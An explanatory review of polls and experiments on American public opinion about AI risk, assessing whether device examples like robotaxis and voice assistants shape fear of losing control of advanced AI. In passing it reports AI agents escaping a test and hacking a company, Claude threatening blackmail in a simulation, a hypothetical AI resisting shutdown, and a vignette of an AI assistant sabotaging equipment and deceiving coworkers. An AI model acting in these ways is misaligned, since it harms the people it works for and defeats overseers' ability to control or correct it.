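| Class | Share of adults | Typical worry about AI | Trust in AI for important decisions | Phone use while driving (1 to 3) | AI or human drivers (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 46% distrust it | 1.39 | 2.64 |
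| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% distrust it | 1.20 | 2.47 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often low | 38% trust it | 1.45 | 2.32 |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% distrust it | 1.19 | 2.42 |

The two classes that worried more about AI also saw all six driving hazards as more serious than the other two classes did. The increase across the four classes was less steady than Rafe and colleagues describe. The Moderate Skeptics worried more about AI than the AI Ambivalent class but saw aggressive driving as slightly less of a problem, and the two most worried classes gave almost the same answers about speeding and phones.

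The comparison of AI with human drivers did not follow the pattern. The Moderate Skeptics rated AI drivers lowest relative to human drivers, while the most worried class was closer to the least worried class. The gap between the most and least worried classes was 0.10 points, about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Extreme worry about bias, privacy and jobs apparently did not make people think much worse of self-driving cars.

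Rafe and colleagues attribute this exception to trust. The AI Ambivalent class fits that explanation, since it trusted AI most and thought best of AI drivers. But they also describe the Moderate Skeptics as the second most distrustful class, when their own figures show less distrust there than in both of the more worried classes. The Extreme Alarm class distrusted AI most and still thought better of AI drivers than the Moderate Skeptics did. Perhaps, as the researchers also suggest, people who were alarmed by bad driving in general saw more room for a machine to improve on it.

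The classes are only a convenient summary. The model assumes that answers within a class are unrelated, but that assumption failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven classes, the most the researchers tried. They rejected a five-class version because one class contained only 1.5% of the sample.

Earlier evidence on familiarity is also mixed. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of Americans from 2018 and 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more likely to support every application except weapons, and people who used ride-sharing apps were more positive about autonomous vehicles. But people were less supportive when the technology would affect their own lives, especially if it would take over a task they usually did themselves.

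Familiarity could therefore weaken a device example as well as strengthen it. Someone who has had many uneventful robotaxi rides may be hard to frighten with a robotaxi example, while someone who loves driving may dislike self-driving cars for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. The study measured support for particular uses, so it doesn't show whether either person would worry more about losing control of AI.

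### Why these correlations cannot establish bridging

A survey finding that people who fear robotaxis also fear advanced AI would not show that the cars caused the wider fear. Some people may fear both because they are uneasy about technology in general.

Two opinions can be strongly correlated because both reflect a general attitude, even if neither influences the other. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for developing AI had a correlation of 0.61 with support for developing high-level machine intelligence, their term for something close to advanced AI. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If people's general attitude to technology had a correlation of 0.78 with each answer, that alone would produce the observed figure, because 0.78 × 0.78 ≈ 0.61.

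People who worried more about AI also saw drunk driving as a bigger problem, even though drunk driving has nothing to do with AI. Rafe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people have broad worldviews that make many dangers seem more or less serious. Age, income, politics and the other personal characteristics they examined explained little about who belonged to which class, so adjusting for them would probably not remove the effect of such a worldview.

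The link between concern about AI and concern about driving hazards could also come from how people fill in questionnaires, since some choose the strongest answer to almost every question. Members of the Extreme Alarm class had between a 74% and a 94% chance of answering "extremely concerned" to each of the six questions about AI. If some of them did so out of habit, they would probably also describe more driving hazards as major problems, even without a worldview connecting the two subjects.

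Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also rated the importance of 13 challenges for managing AI, including safe autonomous vehicles and value alignment, which means making AI systems' aims match human values. On a scale from 0 to 3, autonomous vehicles averaged 2.56 and alignment averaged 2.55. All 13 averages were between 2.47 and 2.62, so the closeness of these two is little evidence of whether people connected the issues.

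Respondents thought alignment problems were 3.6 percentage points more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the United States. There was no detectable difference for autonomous vehicles. This fits the idea that self-driving cars feel closer to people's lives than problems with AI's values do, but nobody tested whether mentioning the cars made those problems feel closer.

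### What pollsters asked in 2026

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The wording makes it easy to express concern, because a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still reasonably be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it. The 73% therefore includes people with very different views of how likely a catastrophe is.

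The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. As in the invented survey about the car story, respondents could choose only one answer, so the result does not show how much they worried about the other danger. Some of the 52% may also have had advanced AI in mind, because a person could use a very capable system to cause a catastrophe.

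This result is a problem for speakers who use devices to illustrate AI risk. Most respondents worried more about people deliberately using AI to do harm. Neither a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane nor a voice assistant that misunderstands a request is an example of that, so a listener who already fears misuse may find either story irrelevant.

Other polls that month asked different questions and found similar levels of worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought development was too fast and 8%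 thought it was too slow. The share who thought it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

About eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. In an interview accompanying the poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, imagined self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35. The trucks work perfectly in this scenario, and Theusch worries about losing his job to them. A self-driving vehicle can thus lead someone to think of a present harm that is neither a reliability problem nor a control problem.

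The questions about survival, the pace of development and human control did not mention cars or voice assistants. In its questionnaires, Pew Research Center (2023, 2025) defined AI for respondents by its abilities, describing it as learning "tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures". This definition may bring voice assistants to mind because they recognise speech, but it does not name them.

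Pollsters sometimes name a machine or a specific use of AI. In a survey described by Our World in Data (2026), YouGov regularly asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. When Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March about AI that reads medical scans, 81% preferred to rely on a combination of AI and a human. The driving question in Pew's 2024 survey is the clearest case of a poll naming a device. But in these surveys, no pollster described a device to a random half of the sample and then asked everyone about advanced AI, so the surveys don't directly test bridging or redirection.

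### How much the wording matters

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five American surveys to see whether the public's negative view of AI depended on how pollsters asked about it. He included only surveys that recruited people at random. Polls that anyone can join may produce very strange results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did.

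In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, but the margin depended on the answers offered. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Some 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times Pew's, even though both pollsters surveyed American adults within a few months of each other.

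Pew's question also focuses on "daily life". Someone who fears extinction but enjoys using a chatbot could truthfully answer that they are more excited than concerned. Someone annoyed by automated customer service could say they are more concerned than excited without ever thinking about advanced AI. The 52% is therefore better evidence of how people feel about ordinary uses of AI than of how many fear losing control of it.

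Some people have no firm opinion about AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Pew often includes "not sure" as an answer to questions about AI. For some questions, around a fifth of people choose it. If a pollster leaves that answer out, many of these people will presumably pick another, and an example mentioned in passing in the question could sway them more than it sways people who have already made up their minds.

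Small changes over time also need careful interpretation. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll questioned 1,277 people. If the August poll was about as large, the difference has a standard error of nearly two points, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a larger change in a Gallup survey, in which nearly 40% thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 31% the year before.

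### Worry is common but few people put AI first

Surveys have also asked directly about extinction, with very different results. *US Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), based on a May 2023 survey of Americans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and found that 27% considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

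| Survey | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction | 12% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| The Argument, 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
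| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The surveys in the table used different questions and samples, so the table does not show a rise from 12% to 73%. The last two rows, from surveys about four months apart, differ by 46 points. Most of that difference is probably because one question was about what people thought was likely and the other was about what concerned them, although events over the summer may also have contributed.

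People who believe AI may be catastrophic do not necessarily think about it often. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all day to day about the negative effects of AI. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried more than that. The 2026 polls measured different kinds of worry, so they cannot show how much that daily worry has grown.

AI was also a low priority for voters in 2026. Only 6% of those polled by The Argument named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought extinction was likely and did name it.

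Of the 27% who thought extinction was likely, about 7% named AI as a top issue (2 divided by 27). Of the other 73%, between 5% and 6% did (4 divided by 73). Rounding makes both numbers uncertain, but people who expected AI to cause extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a political priority. A five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which studies how the public thinks about AI risk, found that AI ranked below more familiar concerns elsewhere too.

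Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too strong, since they may put the cost of living and health care first. People may also doubt that a politician could do anything about extinction, or expect it to happen long after the next election.

In a discussion of the poll, Jain argued that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. For example, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. If Jain is right, direct experience makes the danger more salient than a warning does. But the example is about harm to jobs, which is already happening, and people who want to protect programmers' jobs may not give any more priority to preventing loss of control over AI.

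The same might be true of devices. A robotaxi that blocks a street could make AI a local political issue, as data centres did before the 2026 midterm elections. Voters would then rank AI as a more important issue because of traffic, just as some were concerned about noise from data centres. In a poll that recorded only the word "AI", this would look like a success for bridging, even if the voters had no interest in advanced AI.

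### Fear of advanced AI and explicit warnings

Devices that use AI were common long before fear of advanced AI was. *General attitudes toward AI* cites a 2018 Gallup finding that 85% of Americans used products with AI in them, such as navigation apps, streaming services and digital assistants on their phones. Yet people surveyed by Zhang and Dafoe that year rated harmful consequences of AI, tied with those of synthetic biology, as the least likely of 15 global risks to occur within ten years. Using these products had evidently not been enough to make the public see AI as one of the most likely global risks.

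That is evidence against the idea that exposure alone produces fear. It is weaker evidence against bridging, which is about what happens when someone uses a device to explain the risk. Few smart speaker owners in 2018 would have heard anyone do this.

Public concern about AI then rose sharply. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and later dropped that wording, but the change probably does not explain the jump in 2023, because the figure hardly moved between the 2021 survey and the next one in December 2022.

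Two things happened at about the same time as that jump. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people began using it. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Annual polls cannot separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of the warning, or either from the effect of the news coverage that followed.

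The warnings were even more prominent in September 2026. OpenAI had said that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and a researcher had left Anthropic over a possible existential threat. In Reuters' poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its 73% figure.

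Many people can therefore come to fear advanced AI while scientists and companies are describing the danger directly. This counts against the strongest argument for using devices as examples, which is that the danger is too abstract for the public to believe without one. But the warnings may not have caused the fear. The same people were also using chatbots, hearing about layoffs and watching films about killer robots, and some of the warnings came with incidents that could have been alarming on their own.

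Some of the polls suggest that the warnings had little effect on broader opinions. Pew found that 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and June 2026, with little movement in between. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% said in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. But both questions are about daily life, and a person can become much more afraid of rogue agents without changing their opinion of the AI they use at work.

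If three-quarters of the public already say they are concerned, a robotaxi story has limited room to raise that number. It could still help people understand why a capable system might pursue the wrong goal, or persuade those who expect a catastrophe to treat it as a political issue. Polls have rarely measured that understanding, and The Argument's figures suggest that even believing extinction is likely has little effect on whether people treat it as a political issue.

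## Experiments that change which kind of AI people see or read about

A few communication researchers have run experiments that come closer than the surveys to testing how examples such as self-driving cars and voice assistants affect people's views of AI risk. They varied the pictures beside a definition of AI, the technology that an article explained, or the examples attached to a list of dangers. Most of the experiments did not measure fear of losing control of advanced AI.

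### Voice assistants, robots and film villains

The closest test of device imagery dates from March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment within an online survey of 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a definition of AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think in ways similar to humans. Participants were then randomly assigned to four groups, which read a positive statement, a negative statement, both, or neither. The positive statement was that some people say AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". The negative one was that some say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity".

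The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of four picture conditions. The first group saw no pictures. The second saw an Amazon Echo Dot (a smart speaker that runs Alexa) and the Siri logo. The third saw two friendly humanoid robots made by SoftBank and Huawei. The fourth saw film villains: Ultron, a Terminator and the logo of Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator series. The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 combinations, with an average of 121 people in each.

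Afterwards, participants said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. They did not ask how worried people were or what they worried about. The score is at best an indirect measure of fear, because someone can fear advanced AI and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps to make it safer.

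The texts had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 after the progress text, 2.41 after the danger text, 2.50 after neither and 2.55 after both. Bingaman and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only between the progress and danger texts (d = 0.17). Support was 0.09 points lower among people who read that AI could end humanity than among people who read neither text, a difference that could easily be chance.

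The pictures had no significant effect by themselves (p = 0.25). With about 455 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 2.8 × √(2/455) ≈ 0.19 standard deviations, or about 0.17 points on the scale.

The published analysis allows a tighter limit. It gives a sum of squares of 3.42 for the pictures, which measures how far apart the four picture groups' averages were. If the averages of two groups of about 457 people differ by D points, they add at least 457 × D²/2 to that sum, so D can't be more than √(3.42/228.5) ≈ 0.12. The margin of error on such a difference is also about 0.12 points, so the true effect of showing people a smart speaker instead of no picture was probably below 0.24 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. A medium-sized effect on support for AI is very unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible.

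The effect of the pictures depended on which text people read (interaction p = 0.01). Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the progress text beside pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the danger text beside pictures of Skynet and Ultron. The standard deviation within these two groups was about 0.84 points, so the difference of 0.48 points is a medium-sized effect (d = 0.57).

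Swapping Skynet for Siri doesn't explain all of that effect, because the text changed too. Changing the text alone made a difference of 0.18 points, averaged over all the pictures. The other 0.30 points came from the pictures, the way they combined with the texts, and chance.

Chance probably contributed a good deal to the gap between the highest and lowest cells. Each cell's average has a standard error of about 0.08 points, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 16 such averages is about 0.29 points from chance alone. The significant interaction is evidence that the combination of text and picture mattered, but the gap between the two most extreme cells exaggerates how much.

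A better test of bridging would compare people who read the danger text beside a picture of the smart speaker with people who read it without a picture. The article doesn't test the difference between these two groups, and it gives exact averages only for the two most extreme groups, showing the others on a chart. With 121 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 or more, twice the difference between the two texts.

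Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from the pictures alone, and that a text with a similar meaning helped them interpret the pictures. If so, a familiar device has no fixed effect on opinion, and its effect depends largely on what people are told about it. But neither text explained what a smart speaker has to do with the end of humanity. The experiment therefore tested pictures of devices, not the examples a person would use to explain how such devices relate to the risks of advanced AI.

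Men and women also responded differently to the pictures, although the article does not report how, so the averages may conceal opposite effects.

The pictures may not have been typical of news coverage either. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from German newspaper and magazine articles about AI and found that they mostly showed people, not robots.

### Articles about one machine

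An earlier experiment used a whole article, which gives people much more information than a picture. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis supervised by Brewer, Obozintsev (2018) had 176 students each read one of four versions of a New York Times story about software that recognises emotions from people's faces and bodily responses. All four described the technology. One added benefits, such as better medical treatment, and another added dangers: insurers could charge customers more if they seemed depressed, and employers could reprimand bored staff. The third included both benefits and dangers, and the fourth included neither.

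The dangers described in the article were harms to privacy and fair treatment, not machines escaping human control. The students then said how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and whether they agreed that machines may become smart enough to control humans. Reading about the benefits or the dangers did not detectably change their answers.

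That result is weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment was small. Even when Obozintsev compared half of the students with the other half, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 or more. The one significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. But the thesis reports more than 30 tests, so we would expect one or two significant results by chance.

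The students' written answers are more informative. Soon after reading the article, they described what came to mind when they heard or read about AI. Most wrote about AI as a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read, and many mentioned robots or the Terminator films. One student wrote of AI "possibly becoming too advanced for us humans to control". Under a strong form of redirection, they would have mentioned spying insurers or faulty gadgets instead.

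A short article about emotion-reading software evidently did not stop most students from thinking about losing control of AI, though it may have stopped some. Every student was given the article, so we can't tell from the thesis whether even more would have mentioned a threat to humanity without it. Obozintsev also had no way to check that the students had read it.

Another experiment had many more participants but measured only their opinions of the machine they read about. For *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave each of 1,151 people in Germany one of six invented newspaper articles about factory robots that work alongside people. The articles contained good or bad news about accidents, jobs or workers' autonomy.

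People who read good news rated the robots' overall value at 60.0% of the maximum, compared with 56.8% for people who read bad news (d = 0.16). The effect on how safe the robots seemed was larger (61.4% compared with 55.8%, d = 0.31). The paper calls this score "perceived risks", but that label is probably a mistake. The score was higher after good news, and the study design diagram lists it as perceived safety.

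News about a machine can therefore change people's opinion of it, at least slightly and for a few minutes. Bridging also requires people to apply what they learned to AI in general, and then to systems far more capable than a factory robot. Brauner and colleagues did not ask about either step.

### Language models and recommendation systems

The most useful recent evidence comes from an experiment designed to answer another question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people view AI differently when writers describe it in human terms. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of published articles. After the researchers excluded people who had failed a comprehension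 test, 815 remained.

Of these, 337 read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 381 read about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix and Amazon. Each packet came in a human-like version and a plain version. People given the human-like version about language models read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The plain version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them" instead.

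The other 97 people read a packet about catastrophic risk. It contained part of a Center for AI Safety paper on AI catastrophes, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account of a simulation in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how probable their results would be if human-like wording had no effect and if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. The results on loss of control were about seven times as probable if it had no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. If someone says that a robotaxi "decided" to enter a closed road, that word alone is therefore unlikely to change many opinions, at least on one hearing.

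*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested human-like designs for a system that helps people make financial decisions. Among 1,256 participants, these designs increased trust, which made the system seem less risky. The experiment measured the perceived risk of that product, not of AI in general.

The catastrophe packet did change some views. On five-point scales, readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Agreement that people might lose control of AI also fell, by 0.14 points, which is strange given that the packet described AI systems seeking power, but this result was inconclusive.

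Average agreement probably fell in every group because the statements participants judged after reading were harder to agree with than the ones they judged before. Before reading, they judged whether AI can influence people's opinions, whether people may rely on it too much and whether advanced AI may become harder to override. Afterwards, they judged whether AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, whether it may cause harms that humans cannot control and whether people may become unable to turn it off.

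| Packet | Readers | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Catastrophic risk | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

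The size of any one fall means little, but the falls can be compared because all five groups answered the same questions and started at almost the same level. Hou and colleagues did not design their experiment for this comparison and do not report a test of it. Agreement fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among people who read about recommendation systems. The p-values in the article imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The 0.37-point gap is therefore close to a medium-sized effect (d = 0.46) and about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

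The same comparison makes the catastrophe packet look more effective. Agreement fell by 0.58 points less among its readers than among people who read about recommendation systems, and by 0.21 points less than among people who read about language models. Hou and colleagues tested whether the change differed from zero, but zero is a poor benchmark if the second set of questions is harder to agree with.

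The comprehension test could have biased the comparison between the two technologies. It excluded 63 of the 400 people who read about language models but only 19 of the 400 who read about recommendation systems. If the 63 were unusually unworried about AI, excluding them would make the language-model packet look more alarming than it was. But to explain the whole gap between the technologies, their agreement would have had to fall by an average of 2.7 points on a scale only four points wide.

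The content of the articles is a more serious problem. People given the language-model packet read that nobody fully understands these models, and were later asked whether they agreed that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. Those who agreed may simply have remembered what they had read. The score averages three statements, so a 1.1-point difference on this one would be enough to produce the entire gap. Hou and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so another researcher could check whether the gap also appears for the statement about turning AI off.

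Readers may also have understood the questions differently. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes on how Netflix suggests films may think of Netflix when asked about "AI systems" and reasonably conclude that people can turn it off, even if their opinion of advanced AI hasn't changed. Similarly, when a speaker uses a robotaxi as an example, the audience may answer a question about "AI" as if it were about cars.

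About 89% of participants had used a chatbot, and 83% had seen recommendations on services such as YouTube, so familiarity cannot easily explain why people who read about one technology answered so differently from those who read about the other. This fits the earlier suggestion that the behaviour an example illustrates matters more than how well people know the product. A recommendation system that helps shops sell more does not illustrate a control problem, while a language model that its own makers cannot explain comes closer to doing so.

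We can't tell which packet caused the gap, because every participant read a packet between the two sets of questions. The language-model packet may have raised concern about losing control, which would be a form of bridging. The recommendation-system packet may have lowered it by making AI seem useful and limited. The gap was specific to concern about control. Ratings of AI's effect on society rose slightly after both packets, by 0.13 points for language models and by between 0.05 and 0.10 for recommendation systems.

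### Adding examples to a list of dangers

A campaigner can also name a danger first and then use a product to illustrate it. Travis M. describes an experiment of this kind in *Study Report*, run by the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about each of 16 dangers from 0 to 4. The dangers ranged from misinformation and job losses to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything). For each danger, 200 people saw a one-sentence definition, while the other 203 also saw a longer description with examples.

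Some of the longer descriptions used familiar products. The one about giving up more and more control to AI used the feeds that choose what people watch on YouTube and TikTok. The one about jobs used Amazon Go, a system that tracks what shoppers pick up and charges them without a cashier. The one about superintelligence instead used two imagined examples, a billion AIs working together and a machine that would try to prevent anyone from stopping it because it had been told to make as much money as possible.

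People who saw the longer descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference", but the experiment was too small to show that. With about 200 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the observed difference would be 0.17 standard deviations, and a study of this size would detect a true effect that small less than half the time.

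The published result also combines all 16 dangers, so it does not show whether the YouTube and TikTok example made people more concerned about giving up control. A separate result for that danger would be close to a test of a device example. But any increase in concern might still come from the rest of the longer description, which argued that people would make fewer and fewer decisions and might lose control over the future.

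People ranked misinformation first among the dangers, giving up control seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, although many of the differences were small. People who were more concerned about one danger also tended to be more concerned about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. There was therefore no sign that caring about jobs or deepfakes reduced people's concern about superintelligence, though this is only a correlation.

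A larger experiment, led by Tabi Ward and summarised in the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, found that the type of example makes a small difference. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each received a story about one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

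Concern about AI risks rose after every story, but some of that rise may have come from answering questions about AI twice, since nobody read an unrelated story. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable. Stories about one victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than stories that gave statistics did (p = 0.016), seemingly because readers found the victim stories more vivid.

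Most of the stories were about present harms, and the post does not say whether people became more worried about advanced AI or only about AI in general. The most compelling story, and the only one set in a hypothetical future, was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. A story can evidently affect readers without involving a familiar product or even a real event.

### The missing experiment

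No published experiment appears to compare explanations of advanced-AI risk with and without a device and then measure concern about losing control.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run with four groups. The first would read an unrelated text, and the second a plain explanation of the danger. The third and fourth would read the same explanation with an example of a robotaxi, which misses a sign in one version and evades a restriction in the other. Everyone would rate their concern about loss of control, malfunctions and an unrelated danger, and describe in their own words what could go wrong with advanced AI.

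At the usual 80% power, detecting a difference of d between two groups takes about 2 × (2.8/d)² people in each, which is 392 for an effect of 0.2 and 1,568 for an effect of 0.1. An effect of 0.1 is the more realistic target, because replacing a promise of progress with a warning about the end of humanity changed support by only 0.17 in the 2020 experiment, and a robotaxi would be one detail in a longer text. An experiment with four groups would therefore need about 6,300 people.

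Asking people the same questions before and after they read the text would roughly halve that number if their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7. Adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is that correlation, so about 800 people per group would be enough, or 3,200 in total. The questions would have to be identical both times, unlike those on loss of control in the experiment by Hou and colleagues. People may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, however, which would hide some of the effect. Paying each person the $3 that Bingaman and colleagues' participants received would cost $9,600, plus whatever the survey company charged.

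## What people infer when a device fails or succeeds

Using a device as an example of the risks of advanced AI works only if people apply what they learn about the device to a different and far more capable system. Psychologists and economists have tested easier versions of this step by showing people one machine's mistakes and asking what they expect from another machine, or from the same machine on another task. They measured trust, expected errors, moral judgements and willingness to use a product, but not fear of losing control of advanced AI.

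### From one algorithm to another

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 people, which found that people generalised an algorithm's failure more widely than a person's. The failures were present-day harms rather than examples of devices failing, and most involved government software that miscalculated people's benefits.

One experiment used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. Arkansas had allotted her 56 hours of home care a week, but in 2016 an algorithm cut this to 32. The 205 participants read a news article that blamed the cut on either the algorithm or a state employee. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another employee, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee (d = 0.36).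 A similar experiment with 202 people who worked or had trained in technology found a gap of about the same size.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people tend to see members of any group they don't belong to as similar, and AI systems are such a group. In one experiment, 502 participants rated the algorithms that do this kind of work around the country as more similar to one another than the employees who do it (5.60 against 4.46). Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. But participants rated similarity and expected errors in the same questionnaire, after the same story, so this result alone cannot show that one caused the other. Scores on a 16-question test about AI did not predict who generalised more.

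Another experiment, with 403 people, directly changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states hire different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common.

| Expected errors, from 1 to 7 | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Differences emphasised | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Emphasising the differences shrank the gap from 0.89 points to 0.19, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. This is better evidence for the explanation, although telling readers in a note that the algorithms have little in common comes close to telling them what to answer.

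Human oversight had a similar effect. Participants' ratings of expected errors averaged 4.30 when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person. In an experiment with 400 people, the gap was detectable only among those whose discomfort with new technology was above a point slightly below the average.

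In all of these experiments, participants read about a failure before they rated the second algorithm, so the results do not show how much the failure itself changed their expectations. Some of the gap may exist because participants already believed that algorithms make more of these mistakes.

The second algorithm also did much the same job as the first. A speaker who draws conclusions about advanced AI from a robotaxi is asking people to generalise much further, and has to explain that advanced AI would be far broader and more capable than the car. The experiment on contractors suggests that stressing such differences may stop people from generalising at all. A company can weaken the example further by pointing out that people supervise its systems, even though nobody knows whether human supervision would work on advanced AI.

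### From one assistant to AI in general

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, came closer to testing the longer leap. Their participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its coworkers could not do their jobs properly, and many got into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software and continued working.

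In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage made participants think worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind. The effect on other assistants did not differ significantly between AIs and humans. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and humans in general. The AI's behaviour affected their view of all AIs, but the human's behaviour did not affect their view of all humans. Participants judged the AI saboteur less harshly than the human one, so greater anger at the AI does not explain why they generalised more from it.

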